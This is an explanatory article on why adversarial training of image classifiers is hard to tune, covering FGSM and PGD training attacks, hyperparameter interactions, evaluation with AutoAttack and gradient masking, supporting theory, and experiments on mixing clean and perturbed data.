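# Why adversarial training is hard to tune

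## What adversarial training is and which settings it needs

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network harder to fool. During training, a program makes small changes to the inputs, chosen to increase the network's error as much as possible, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, and most of the evidence on how to set it up still comes from them. Its results depend on many settings, several of which ordinary training doesn't have.

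An image network labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The same network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a faint, carefully computed pattern of noise was added, although a person sees no difference between the two pictures. Adversarial training addresses this problem. The example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), and *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints it with these figures.

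An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. For images, it is usually the largest change allowed to any one pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, so no pixel value on the scale from 0 to 255 may change by more than 8. This budget also appears in papers as 8 or 0.031.

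### The objective

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network's answer for input x moves away from the correct label y. Adversarial training puts the worst loss within the budget in place of the loss on the clean image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the formulation that later work adopted:

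$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In the formula, δ is the pattern added to the image, and the condition under "max" keeps its largest entry within ε. In the inner half, the attacker looks for the pattern that raises the loss most while the network is held fixed. In the outer half, the trainer looks for weights that make this worst-case loss small on average over the data D. If the whole expression were close to zero, hardly any alteration within this limit could fool the network.

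Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with an attack, called the training attack. The network learns to resist only what that attack can find. The attack has to run again on every batch because each weight update changes the network. Mądry and colleagues then updated the weights using the gradient of the loss at the attacked images. Danskin's theorem supports this step when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily in their experiments. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) starts from the same objective.

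### Two training attacks: FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. A forward pass through the network gives the loss, and a backward pass gives its gradient with respect to the image, which shows for every pixel whether a higher value would raise or lower the loss. FGSM keeps only the direction and moves every pixel by the full budget:

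$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The reasoning behind it starts from a linear model. If a model adds up n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of average size m, the worst pattern within a budget of ε shifts the sum by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. With an average weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the shift is about 0.96, even though the changes are hard to see. A deep network isn't linear, so its gradient is reliable only close to the image, and one long step can miss the worst point.

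Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps of size α and looks at the gradient again after each:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

PGD usually starts from a random change within the budget ε. At each step it computes the gradient at the current altered image, moves every pixel by α, and clips any change larger than ε back to ε. PGD-n means n steps. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. If the random start raises one pixel by 3 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the change grows to 5, 7 and then 9, which is clipped to 8.

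The two founding papers also used the altered images differently. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images equally. They wrote that this first guess worked well enough that they saw no need to try others. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples alone. They had found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget showed no resistance to PGD.

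### The settings

A recipe is the full set of training choices, including those that a paper does not present as part of its method. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compares the recipes of 21 papers that used CIFAR-10. Their training lengths ranged from 30 to 300 epochs (passes through the data), and their batch sizes from 32 to 256. The table lists ten choices that every recipe must include, with example values from Pang and colleagues and from the two founding papers.

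| Setting | What it fixes | Example values | Only in adversarial training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget ε | Largest change per pixel value | 8/255 on CIFAR-10; 0.3 on MNIST (scale 0 to 1) | Yes |
| Number of attack steps | How long the attack searches | 1 (FGSM); 7 on CIFAR-10; 40 on MNIST | Yes |
| Step size α | How far each attack step moves | 2/255 on CIFAR-10; 0.01 on MNIST | Yes |
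| Random start | Where the attack begins | The clean image; uniform noise; Gaussian noise | Yes |
| Mixing ratio | Share of training examples that are perturbed | 0.5; 1.0 | Yes |
| Attack schedule | How attack strength changes during training | Constant; ε rising from 0 to 8/255 over 15 epochs | Yes |
| Learning-rate schedule | Size of the weight updates over time | 0.1, cut tenfold at epochs 100 and 105 of 110 | No |
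| Weight decay | How strongly training pulls weights towards zero | 0.0001 to 0.0005 | No |
| Normalisation mode | Which averages the network uses while the attack runs | Current batch; running averages | Yes, as a choice for the attack |
| Stopping rule | Which epoch supplies the final model | Last epoch; epoch with the best PGD-10 accuracy | No, but the robust criterion is new |

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal values by their mean and spread. In training mode these layers use the statistics of the current batch, and in evaluation mode they use averages collected over earlier batches. Training mode is the obvious choice for ordinary training. Adversarial training also runs the network to build the altered images, and it can use either mode for this step, so the normalisation mode is another setting to choose.

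Some attack settings constrain each other. An attack that starts at the clean image can reach the edge of the budget ε only if the number of steps times the step size is at least ε. Four steps of 2/255 are just enough for a budget of 8/255. If the budget increases to 12/255 but the number and size of the steps stay the same, the attack still can't go beyond 8/255.

Adversarial training also can't simply reuse the values chosen for settings it shares with ordinary training. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, studied recipes that begin with ordinary training and then switch to adversarial training. Learning rate, momentum and batch size can differ between the two phases, and the share of epochs given to each phase is another setting. The stopping rule changes too. In earlier work, Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that error on clean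 validation images had levelled off while error on adversarial ones had not, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop. The choice of measure matters more in PGD training, where robustness on test images can decline late in a run while it still rises on training images, a problem called robust overfitting.

### What a training run costs

An ordinary weight update needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Each PGD step needs another forward and backward pass to compute the gradient with respect to the image. An update with n attack steps therefore needs n + 1 of these pairs of passes, so PGD-10 training takes about 11 times as much compute as ordinary training. If the attack runs on only a share r of the examples, the factor falls to about 1 + rn, or 6 for PGD-10 at a mixing ratio of 0.5.

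Measured training times are close to this count. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reported 780 minutes for ordinary training of a CIFAR-10 network and 5,418 minutes for PGD-7 training, a factor of 6.9 where the count gives 8. The paper's own method gets the image gradient and the weight gradient from the same backward pass and repeats each batch several times in a row. With eight repeats, it took 785 minutes and matched the robustness of the PGD-7 network, but it adds a new setting, the number of repeats. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reported that one epoch of one-step FGSM training takes as much computation as two ordinary epochs. However, a network trained this way can suddenly lose all its robustness to multi-step attacks, which is called catastrophic overfitting.

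Tuning multiplies the computing time because each combination of settings needs its own run. Three values for each of five settings make 243 combinations. If an ordinary run takes one hour, trying them all takes 243 hours with ordinary training and about 2,670 hours with PGD-10. Three values for all ten settings in the table would make 59,049 combinations, which would take more than 70 years with PGD-10 on a single machine. Mendes and colleagues used about 50,000 GPU hours to test 19,208 configurations, each for at most 16 epochs. Most studies have enough computing time to vary only one or two settings and must take the rest from earlier papers.

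### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a specified attack alters them. Ordinary networks have high clean accuracy but very low robust accuracy. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Shafahi and colleagues reached 95.01% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy under the PGD-20 attack. *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues, 2019) reports 99.3% clean accuracy and 0.4% robust accuracy for an ordinary network on photographs of house numbers.

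Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, so a reported figure has to name the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20, all with the same budget. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but when an attack fails, a better search might still find an alteration that works. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and a weak attack gives a loose limit.

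Adversarial training has improved a lot since 2017, but it still lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 98 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same strong attacks. The models average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy, and the most robust one reaches 93.6% and 75.28%. On average, their clean accuracy is about 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a closely related design.

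### Why a model can pass PGD-10 and fail AutoAttack

RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it because many published robustness figures had turned out to be too high. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest alteration that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

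Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and for 13 models the drop was larger than 10 percentage points. One model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.45%. Another model had 89.48% accuracy under the first of the four attacks but 0% under the full set.

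Gaps of that size usually come from gradient masking, where weak gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), the gradient at the image then does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. PGD follows the gradient, so it moves in the wrong direction or does not move.

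One cause is overconfidence. PGD normally climbs the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers. When a network gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of this loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 model by dividing its raw output scores by a constant. This left the model's decisions unchanged but restored the gradient, and PGD then fooled the model on many more images. For the second PGD attack in AutoAttack, they designed a loss that such scaling does not affect. It divides the gap between the scores of the correct class and the best wrong class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. More recently, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traced zero gradients in networks that read voting marks to the same kind of rounding.

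Increasing n, the number of PGD steps, does not guard against gradient masking, because extra steps do not help when the gradient is zero. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, listed signs of masking: one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, attacks without access to the gradient beat attacks with it, random search finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, and allowing much larger perturbations barely raises the attack's success rate. Seven of the nine defences they examined relied on masked gradients, but they judged that PGD adversarial training did not.

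Even without gradient masking, the two tests give different figures. A network that Pang and colleagues trained with a standard PGD recipe had 53.58% robust accuracy under PGD-10 and 48.51% under AutoAttack. That five-point difference is larger than many of the improvements that papers report, so a PGD-10 figure from one paper is hard to compare with an AutoAttack figure from another. Researchers still use PGD-10 because it needs far less computation. One run takes ten gradient steps, while AutoAttack takes about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries on an image that withstands all its attacks. Pang and colleagues, like many others, used PGD-10 accuracy to choose which epoch's model to keep and ran AutoAttack afterwards. Tuning by PGD-10 is risky because a setting can raise the score by masking gradients without making the network more robust.

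## What theory says about why the settings interact

In adversarial training, each weight update changes the images that the attack produces next, and those images determine the following update, whereas in ordinary training the data stay the same. The best learning rate, training length and mixing ratio can therefore depend on the attack, and the attack's quality can depend on them. Mathematical results explain several of these links, mostly for small models or under assumptions that real networks only partly meet.

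### What the weight gradient requires of the attack

For one training image, let f(θ) be the inner maximum of the training objective. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives the slope of f. It assumes that the loss and its weight gradient are continuous. Let S*(θ) be the set of changes that reach the maximum. If the weights move in a direction v, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

$$D_v f(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} \big\langle v,\ \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\big\rangle$$

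If only one change δ* reaches the maximum, this reduces to the gradient that PGD training uses, ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y).

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that the theorem does not cover an attack that stops short of the maximum, because the attack then gives the gradient at a different image. Mądry and colleagues argued in partial defence that if the attack finds the maximum within some smaller region, the theorem holds for that region, and the update lowers the loss against an attacker confined to it. But the network then trains against a smaller set of changes than the recipe specifies, and longer training does not correct this bias. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a worse case, in which the gradient at a wrongly chosen point is zero and training stalls.

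The same attack can also become weaker as the network changes. In an invented example, a perturbation δ, measured in units of the budget, runs from −1 to 1 and adds δ − kδ² to the loss, where k depends on the weights. The slope at δ = 0 is always 1, so FGSM always moves to δ = 1. With k = 0.4, this is the maximum and adds 0.6. With k = 1, the maximum is 0.25 at δ = 0.5, while FGSM adds nothing. With k = 2, FGSM lowers the loss by 1. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget would find the maximum in all three cases, given at least four steps. An attack setting that works early in a run may therefore fail later, depending on how far the learning rate and training length have moved the weights. Catastrophic overfitting in FGSM training is an extreme case of this weakening.

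An attack can also maximise the wrong quantity. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on classification error, so lowering it also limits the error, but an attack can raise it without causing a misclassification. Suppose the network gives one altered image a probability of 0.40 on the correct class and 0.30 on each of two others. It still classifies the image correctly, with a cross-entropy of 0.92. Suppose it gives another altered image 0.45 on the correct class and 0.55 on a single wrong one. It misclassifies this image, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore select the first image, even though only the second causes an error.

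In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) therefore gave the attacker and the trainer different objectives. The attacker maximises a wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, while the trainer still minimises cross-entropy. In a talk with the same title, co-author Cevher showed training curves without robust overfitting for this method. If that holds more widely, the choice of attack loss also affects when training should stop.

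### When several changes are equally bad

Mądry and colleagues also concluded from Danskin's theorem that a step against the gradient at any one maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, if that gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*. When several changes to the input tie for the maximum, a direction is sure to lower the worst-case loss only if it lowers the loss for all of them.

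Cevher presents the counterexample with a single weight θ, a loss of θδ, and a δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives the same loss, so the attack may return δ = 1. The gradient is then 1, so the training step moves θ below zero and the worst-case loss rises. A smaller learning rate makes the rise smaller but cannot prevent it.

In that case θ was already at its best value, but the problem can also arise at other values. Suppose two changes tie, with weight gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). A small step of size t against the gradient (1, 2) lowers one loss by about 5t but raises the other by about 3t. A step against the average of the two gradients, (1, 0), lowers both by about t. Latorre and colleagues used this idea to build Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), a method that generates several adversarial examples. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial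 Robustness* (2024) explains that DDi then looks for the best linear combination of their gradients.

It isn't clear how much this matters in practice. Exact ties between losses with conflicting gradients occur at a negligible fraction of possible weight settings, but training tends to move towards them because lowering the highest loss brings it level with the next. Cevher also showed that attacks on the same image from different random starts produced clearly different changes to the image with similar losses. The random start can therefore alter the direction of a weight update.

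On CIFAR-10, DDi gained robustness faster than PGD training early on in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation. But PGD training did better in networks with batch normalisation and ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative values to zero. Latorre and colleagues wrote that current theory cannot explain this.

### How the budget changes the loss surface

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied how ε affects the loss surface. They used an example with one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)), which falls as θ decreases. The attacker may move x by up to ε. The worst input is 1 − ε when θ is negative and 1 + ε when θ is positive, so the slope of the worst-case loss jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2 as θ rises through zero.

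With a budget of 0.6, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8. Both push θ downwards, as they should. With a budget of 1.2, the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1, so the minimum is at θ = 0, where the classifier's weight is zero and its output does not depend on its input. Liu and colleagues proved that a large enough budget always has this effect on linear classifiers.

The jump in slope also links the budget to the learning rate. Near a smooth minimum the gradient shrinks, so the steps get shorter even at a constant learning rate. In the example with a budget of 1.2, the gradient near the minimum stays at about −0.1 or 1.1. At a learning rate of 0.1, θ keeps moving by about 0.01 or 0.11, and only a lower learning rate can make it settle. For more general models with smooth losses, Liu and colleagues derived the bound

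$$\|\nabla f(\theta_1) - \nabla f(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\,\varepsilon\, L_{\theta x}$$

Here f is the worst-case loss averaged over the data. The constants L_θθ and L_θx limit how fast the weight gradient can change with the weights and with the input. The last term is proportional to ε and remains even when the two weight settings are almost identical. Since this is an upper bound, it allows sudden jumps in the gradient but doesn't prove that a particular network has them.

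Liu and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this theory. With larger budgets, networks had smaller gradients and their weights moved more slowly during the first 2,000 updates, but gradients were larger during the last 2,000. These networks also ended in sharper minima, where small weight changes raise the loss more. When Liu and colleagues moved the weights slightly each way along the steepest direction, the two resulting networks had clearly different adversarial examples. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* also reports larger and more variable gradients than in ordinary training, which slows the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum. A learning rate tuned for one budget may therefore work poorly for another. Raising ε gradually is one response, but the theory does not give the best rate of increase.

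### A critical attack strength

When the budget ε is small enough, adversarial training should behave much like ordinary training. In *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) found that, for linear regression with d input features and n training examples, the critical value ε* is of the order of √(d/n). Here ε limits the overall length of the change to an input, not its largest entry. Far below ε*, the weights follow nearly the same path in both kinds of training. Far above it, the paths differ, and if d stays comparable to n, adversarial training drives the weights to zero.

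This "phase transition" describes what happens as d and n grow, so it does not give an exact threshold for a particular dataset. For deep networks, Xing and colleagues defined ε* in practice as the largest budget at which the adversarial training loss stays at or below the clean test loss of an ordinary network. For one CIFAR-10 network, that clean test loss was 0.1837. The adversarial training loss was 0.1802 at a budget of 0.5/255 and 0.2148 at 1/255, so they put ε* at about 0.5/255. The table compares some of their estimates with the budgets researchers usually choose.

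| Data | Network | Training images | Estimated ε* | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 50,000 | 0.5/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 10,000 | 3.3/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 | 50,000 | 1.0/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 | 25,000 | 4.0/255 | 8/255 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | PreActResNet-18 | 50,000 | 4.9/255 | 8/255 |
| MNIST | Small network, 128 hidden units | 50,000 | 48.0/255 | 76.5/255 |
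| MNIST | Small network, 16 hidden units | 50,000 | 26.1/255 | 76.5/255 |

The usual budget is above the critical strength ε* in every row, and is 16 times ε* for CIFAR-10 with all its training images. Settings that work for ordinary training therefore have no theoretical guarantee of working here. ε* also depends on the amount of data and the size of the network, so the same budget of 8/255 can be a different kind of problem on two datasets.

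The formula from linear regression correctly predicts that more data lowers ε*, but not by how much. Five times as many images should lower ε* by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, but on CIFAR-10 it fell by a factor of 6.6. A larger network also doesn't always raise ε*. Making another CIFAR-10 network ten times as wide left the estimate at 1.1/255. Xing and colleagues present ε* as a way to diagnose how far adversarial training departs from ordinary training, and they say explicitly that it is not a rule for choosing the budget.

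### How a small change in the mixing ratio can change the best solution

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple synthetic dataset in which clean and robust accuracy conflict. Each example has the label +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label with probability p. Each of d weak features has a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging many of them removes most of the noise. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the average has the correct sign more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature to −0.03 times the label, and the average then almost always has the wrong sign. The same change is far too small to flip the strong feature, whose value is 1 or −1.

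Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − a has robust accuracy of at most ap/(1 − p) against this attacker. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. This conflict is part of the data distribution, so more data cannot remove it.

The following illustration, after Tsipras and colleagues, shows what this means for the mixing ratio r. Classifier A uses the strong feature and scores 0.90 on both clean and attacked examples. Classifier B uses the weak features and scores 0.99 on clean examples and 0.01 on attacked ones. On the mixture, B scores

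$$0.99\,(1-r) + 0.01\,r = 0.99 - 0.98\,r$$

The two classifiers score equally at r = 0.09/0.98, or about 0.092. At a ratio of 0.05, B is better, with a score of 0.941. At 0.15, A is better because B's score has dropped to 0.843. If training always found the better classifier, increasing the ratio from 0.05 to 0.15 would raise robust accuracy from 0.01 to 0.90. If the strong feature were less reliable and A scored only 0.70, the switch would come at r = 0.29/0.98, or about 0.296. A ratio of 0.2 would then give a robust classifier on the first dataset and a fragile one on the second.

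The threshold also depends on the budget. In the next table, B's clean accuracy stays at 0.99, and its accuracy under weaker attacks is calculated from the same normal distribution.

| Budget | B's accuracy under attack | Switch if A scores 0.90 | Switch if A scores 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| η/2 | 0.88 | r ≈ 0.80 | None: B is always better |
| η | 0.50 | r ≈ 0.18 | r ≈ 0.59 |
| 2η | 0.01 | r ≈ 0.09 | r ≈ 0.30 |

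A training attack that changes the input by only half the allowed amount would have the same effect as halving the budget. The mixing ratio, the budget and the number of attack steps therefore cannot be chosen separately, even in this simple setting.

The illustration leaves out classifiers that combine both kinds of feature. This hardly matters at a budget of 2η or more, because the bound from Tsipras and colleagues implies that no combination can beat the better of A and B by more than about 0.01 on the mixture. At smaller budgets, combinations can do better than both. Real images also have features of many different strengths, so a network could gradually stop using the weakest ones as r rises, instead of switching suddenly. Training also minimises a loss rather than the number of errors, and a few confident errors can raise the loss a lot, which would move the threshold.

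Researchers disagree about how far the conflict applies to real images. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a survey, cites work suggesting that the trade-off may come from current training methods instead of being inherent. Tsipras and colleagues proved only that a conflict can exist in the data. In their experiments with few training examples, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST.

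### Why training may not reach the best solution

Even when the robust classifier is the best one, alternating between attack and training may fail to find it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies linear classifiers on similar data. In the training it studies, the attacker finds the exact worst change for the current weights, and the trainer then fits the weights fully to the attacked data.

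A weak feature might have a mean of 0.01 for the positive class when the attack budget is 0.02. If its weight is positive, the attack lowers the mean to −0.01, and retraining gives the feature a negative weight. The next attack raises the mean to 0.03, so the weight becomes positive again. Balcan and colleagues proved that with enough weak features and strong enough regularisation (a penalty on large weights), this process never settles.

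In one simulation with a strong feature that was right 70% of the time, alternating training reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Both accuracies were 70% when the loss directly included the formula for the worst change to the input, so that the optimiser took account of how the attack would respond to each weight change.

Alternating training did much worse with more weight updates between attacks. When Balcan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, the two methods had similar robust accuracy with one update per attack. The robust accuracy of alternating training fell by about 10 points with two updates per attack and by almost 20 with three. A higher learning rate might have a similar effect, because it also moves the weights further before the attack runs again. Normal PGD training makes one small update per attack, so it is much less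 exposed to this problem than the version in the proof.

No general method is likely to solve every problem of this form efficiently. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) studied local min-max points, where neither side can gain more than a small tolerance by making a small move. For smooth functions, such points always exist if the allowed moves are small enough. Finding one is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, which includes finding Nash equilibria of games. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a generally fast algorithm for finding it.

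Daskalakis and colleagues also proved a limit for algorithms that can only query the function and its gradient. In the worst case, the number of queries these algorithms need grows exponentially with the number of variables, even when the function is fairly smooth and the tolerance is moderate. For ordinary minimisation, the number needed to find an approximate local minimum grows only in proportion to one over the tolerance.

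An earlier proof that min-max optimization is PPAD-hard used constraints that tie the two sides' choices together. Adversarial training has no such constraints, because the permitted changes to an image do not depend on the weights. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard even when each side has its own limits. They also contrast min-max problems with gradient descent on a single loss, where a quantity keeps falling and so measures progress. Min-max problems have no such quantity in general, which fits the common observation that min-max algorithms cycle.

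These hardness results concern the hardest functions anyone could construct, and image classification may be much easier. They also concern finding a stable pair of choices, where neither the trainer nor the attacker gains by moving, while adversarial training needs only weights with a low worst-case loss. Suppose the trainer picks x and the attacker picks y, both between 0 and 1, and the loss is (x − y)². No pair is stable, because the trainer gains by moving towards y and the attacker gains by moving away from x. The trainer still has a best choice, x = 0.5, which keeps the worst-case loss to 0.25.

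### What small models cannot predict about deep networks

In the models of Tsipras and Balcan, the features exist before training, and training only sets their weights. A deep network also learns the features, so changing ε or r can alter which features it has. Nobody can measure values such as p and η from a set of photographs, and the constants in Liu and colleagues' bound are unknown for a real network. The theory therefore gives reasons to expect thresholds and interactions, but not a way to predict the ratio, budget or learning rate at which they will appear.

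Some predictions also fail outright. Liu and colleagues noted that their proof about large budgets does not apply to deep networks, whose loss is not convex (bowl-shaped), although some of their networks did end up giving a constant answer. They also noted that networks trained on weak adversarial examples, which take little computation to make, still resisted stronger attacks. Such training violates the main condition of Danskin's theorem, and Liu and colleagues could not explain why it worked.

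## Experiments on mixing clean and perturbed data

Goodfellow and colleagues weighted clean and perturbed images equally, and Mądry and colleagues trained on perturbed images only, but neither group compared its choice with other mixing ratios. In later experiments that did, the effect of choosing the wrong ratio ranged from almost nothing to the loss of almost all robustness. The test attack, the number of attack steps used in training and the network's normalisation layers explain much of this variation.

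### Equal weights and part-perturbed batches

The loss of Goodfellow and colleagues counts every image twice, once clean and once perturbed:

$$\tilde{L} = \alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

With α at 0.5, adversarial training even lowered the clean test error on MNIST, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Using 0.5 then became customary. In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) kept it "for simplicity" and left the search for a better value to future work. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also uses 0.5, for small synthetic models.

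Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took the method to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In each batch of m images they replaced k clean images with perturbed versions, and they gave the perturbed ones a weight λ in the loss:

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}} L + \lambda \sum_{\text{perturbed}} L\Big)$$

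"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" used batches of m = 32 examples, of which k = 16 were adversarial, and gave each adversarial example a weight of λ = 0.3 in the loss, relative to 1 for a clean example. Adversarial examples therefore made up half the batch but only 4.8/20.8, or about 0.23, of the total weight. Someone repeating the experiment needs to know λ as well as the fraction of the batch that was adversarial.

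"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" perturbed its training images with an attack that takes one step towards the class the network rates least likely. It drew the perturbation size, ε, at random for each image, up to 16 pixel levels, because networks trained with one fixed ε resisted only perturbations of that size. The table shows the results of varying k, the number of perturbed images in each batch. The second column assumes that λ, the weight of a perturbed image in the loss relative to a clean one, stayed at 0.3.

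| Perturbed images out of 32 | Share of loss weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the one-step attack, ε = 2 | Accuracy under the one-step attack, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.2% | 31.5% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 78.3% | 71.7% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 0.09 | 78.1% | 73.2% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 0.23 | 77.6% | 73.8% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 0.47 | 77.1% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 1.00 | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% |

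Including four perturbed images per batch produced most of the gain in robustness. Using more than 16 added almost no robustness and lowered clean accuracy by about one more percentage point, so Kurakin and colleagues chose 16.

However, the test used the same one-step attack as the training. Against a multi-step version of that attack with ε = 16, Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 1.5% accuracy and an ordinary one had 0.7%. The table therefore shows resistance to one weak attack and is weak evidence of the best ratio for robustness in general. They also tried training on multi-step examples, without success, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

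### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but 88.7% of images perturbed with ε = 8. This is odd because an attack should not make images easier to classify.

FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the pattern it adds depends on that label. For a linear classifier with two classes and weights w, FGSM subtracts ε·sign(w) from every positive example and adds it to every negative one. A network that recognises these two patterns can infer the label without using the rest of the image.

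Kurakin and colleagues named this effect label leaking. They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label, as with their least-likely-class attack. It also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their patterns are more varied. They also found that 79 out of 10,000 labels leaked at ε = 0.3 in the original MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues.

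Label leaking can spoil a comparison of different ratios of perturbed to clean data. A higher ratio trains the network more to recognise FGSM patterns, so its FGSM accuracy may rise even if its robustness does not. Mądry and colleagues attributed their FGSM-trained networks' failure against PGD to label leaking. These networks also did poorly on clean images.

### Perturbed data only, and the TRADES penalty

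A mixing ratio of 1.0 follows directly from the min-max objective, which has no separate term for clean images. The attacker is allowed to leave an image unchanged, so the worst-case loss is never lower than the clean loss, and reducing the worst-case loss also limits the clean loss. Even so, PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network by about 8 points. Their smallest networks could learn the task from clean images, but when trained on PGD examples they gave the same answer for every image.

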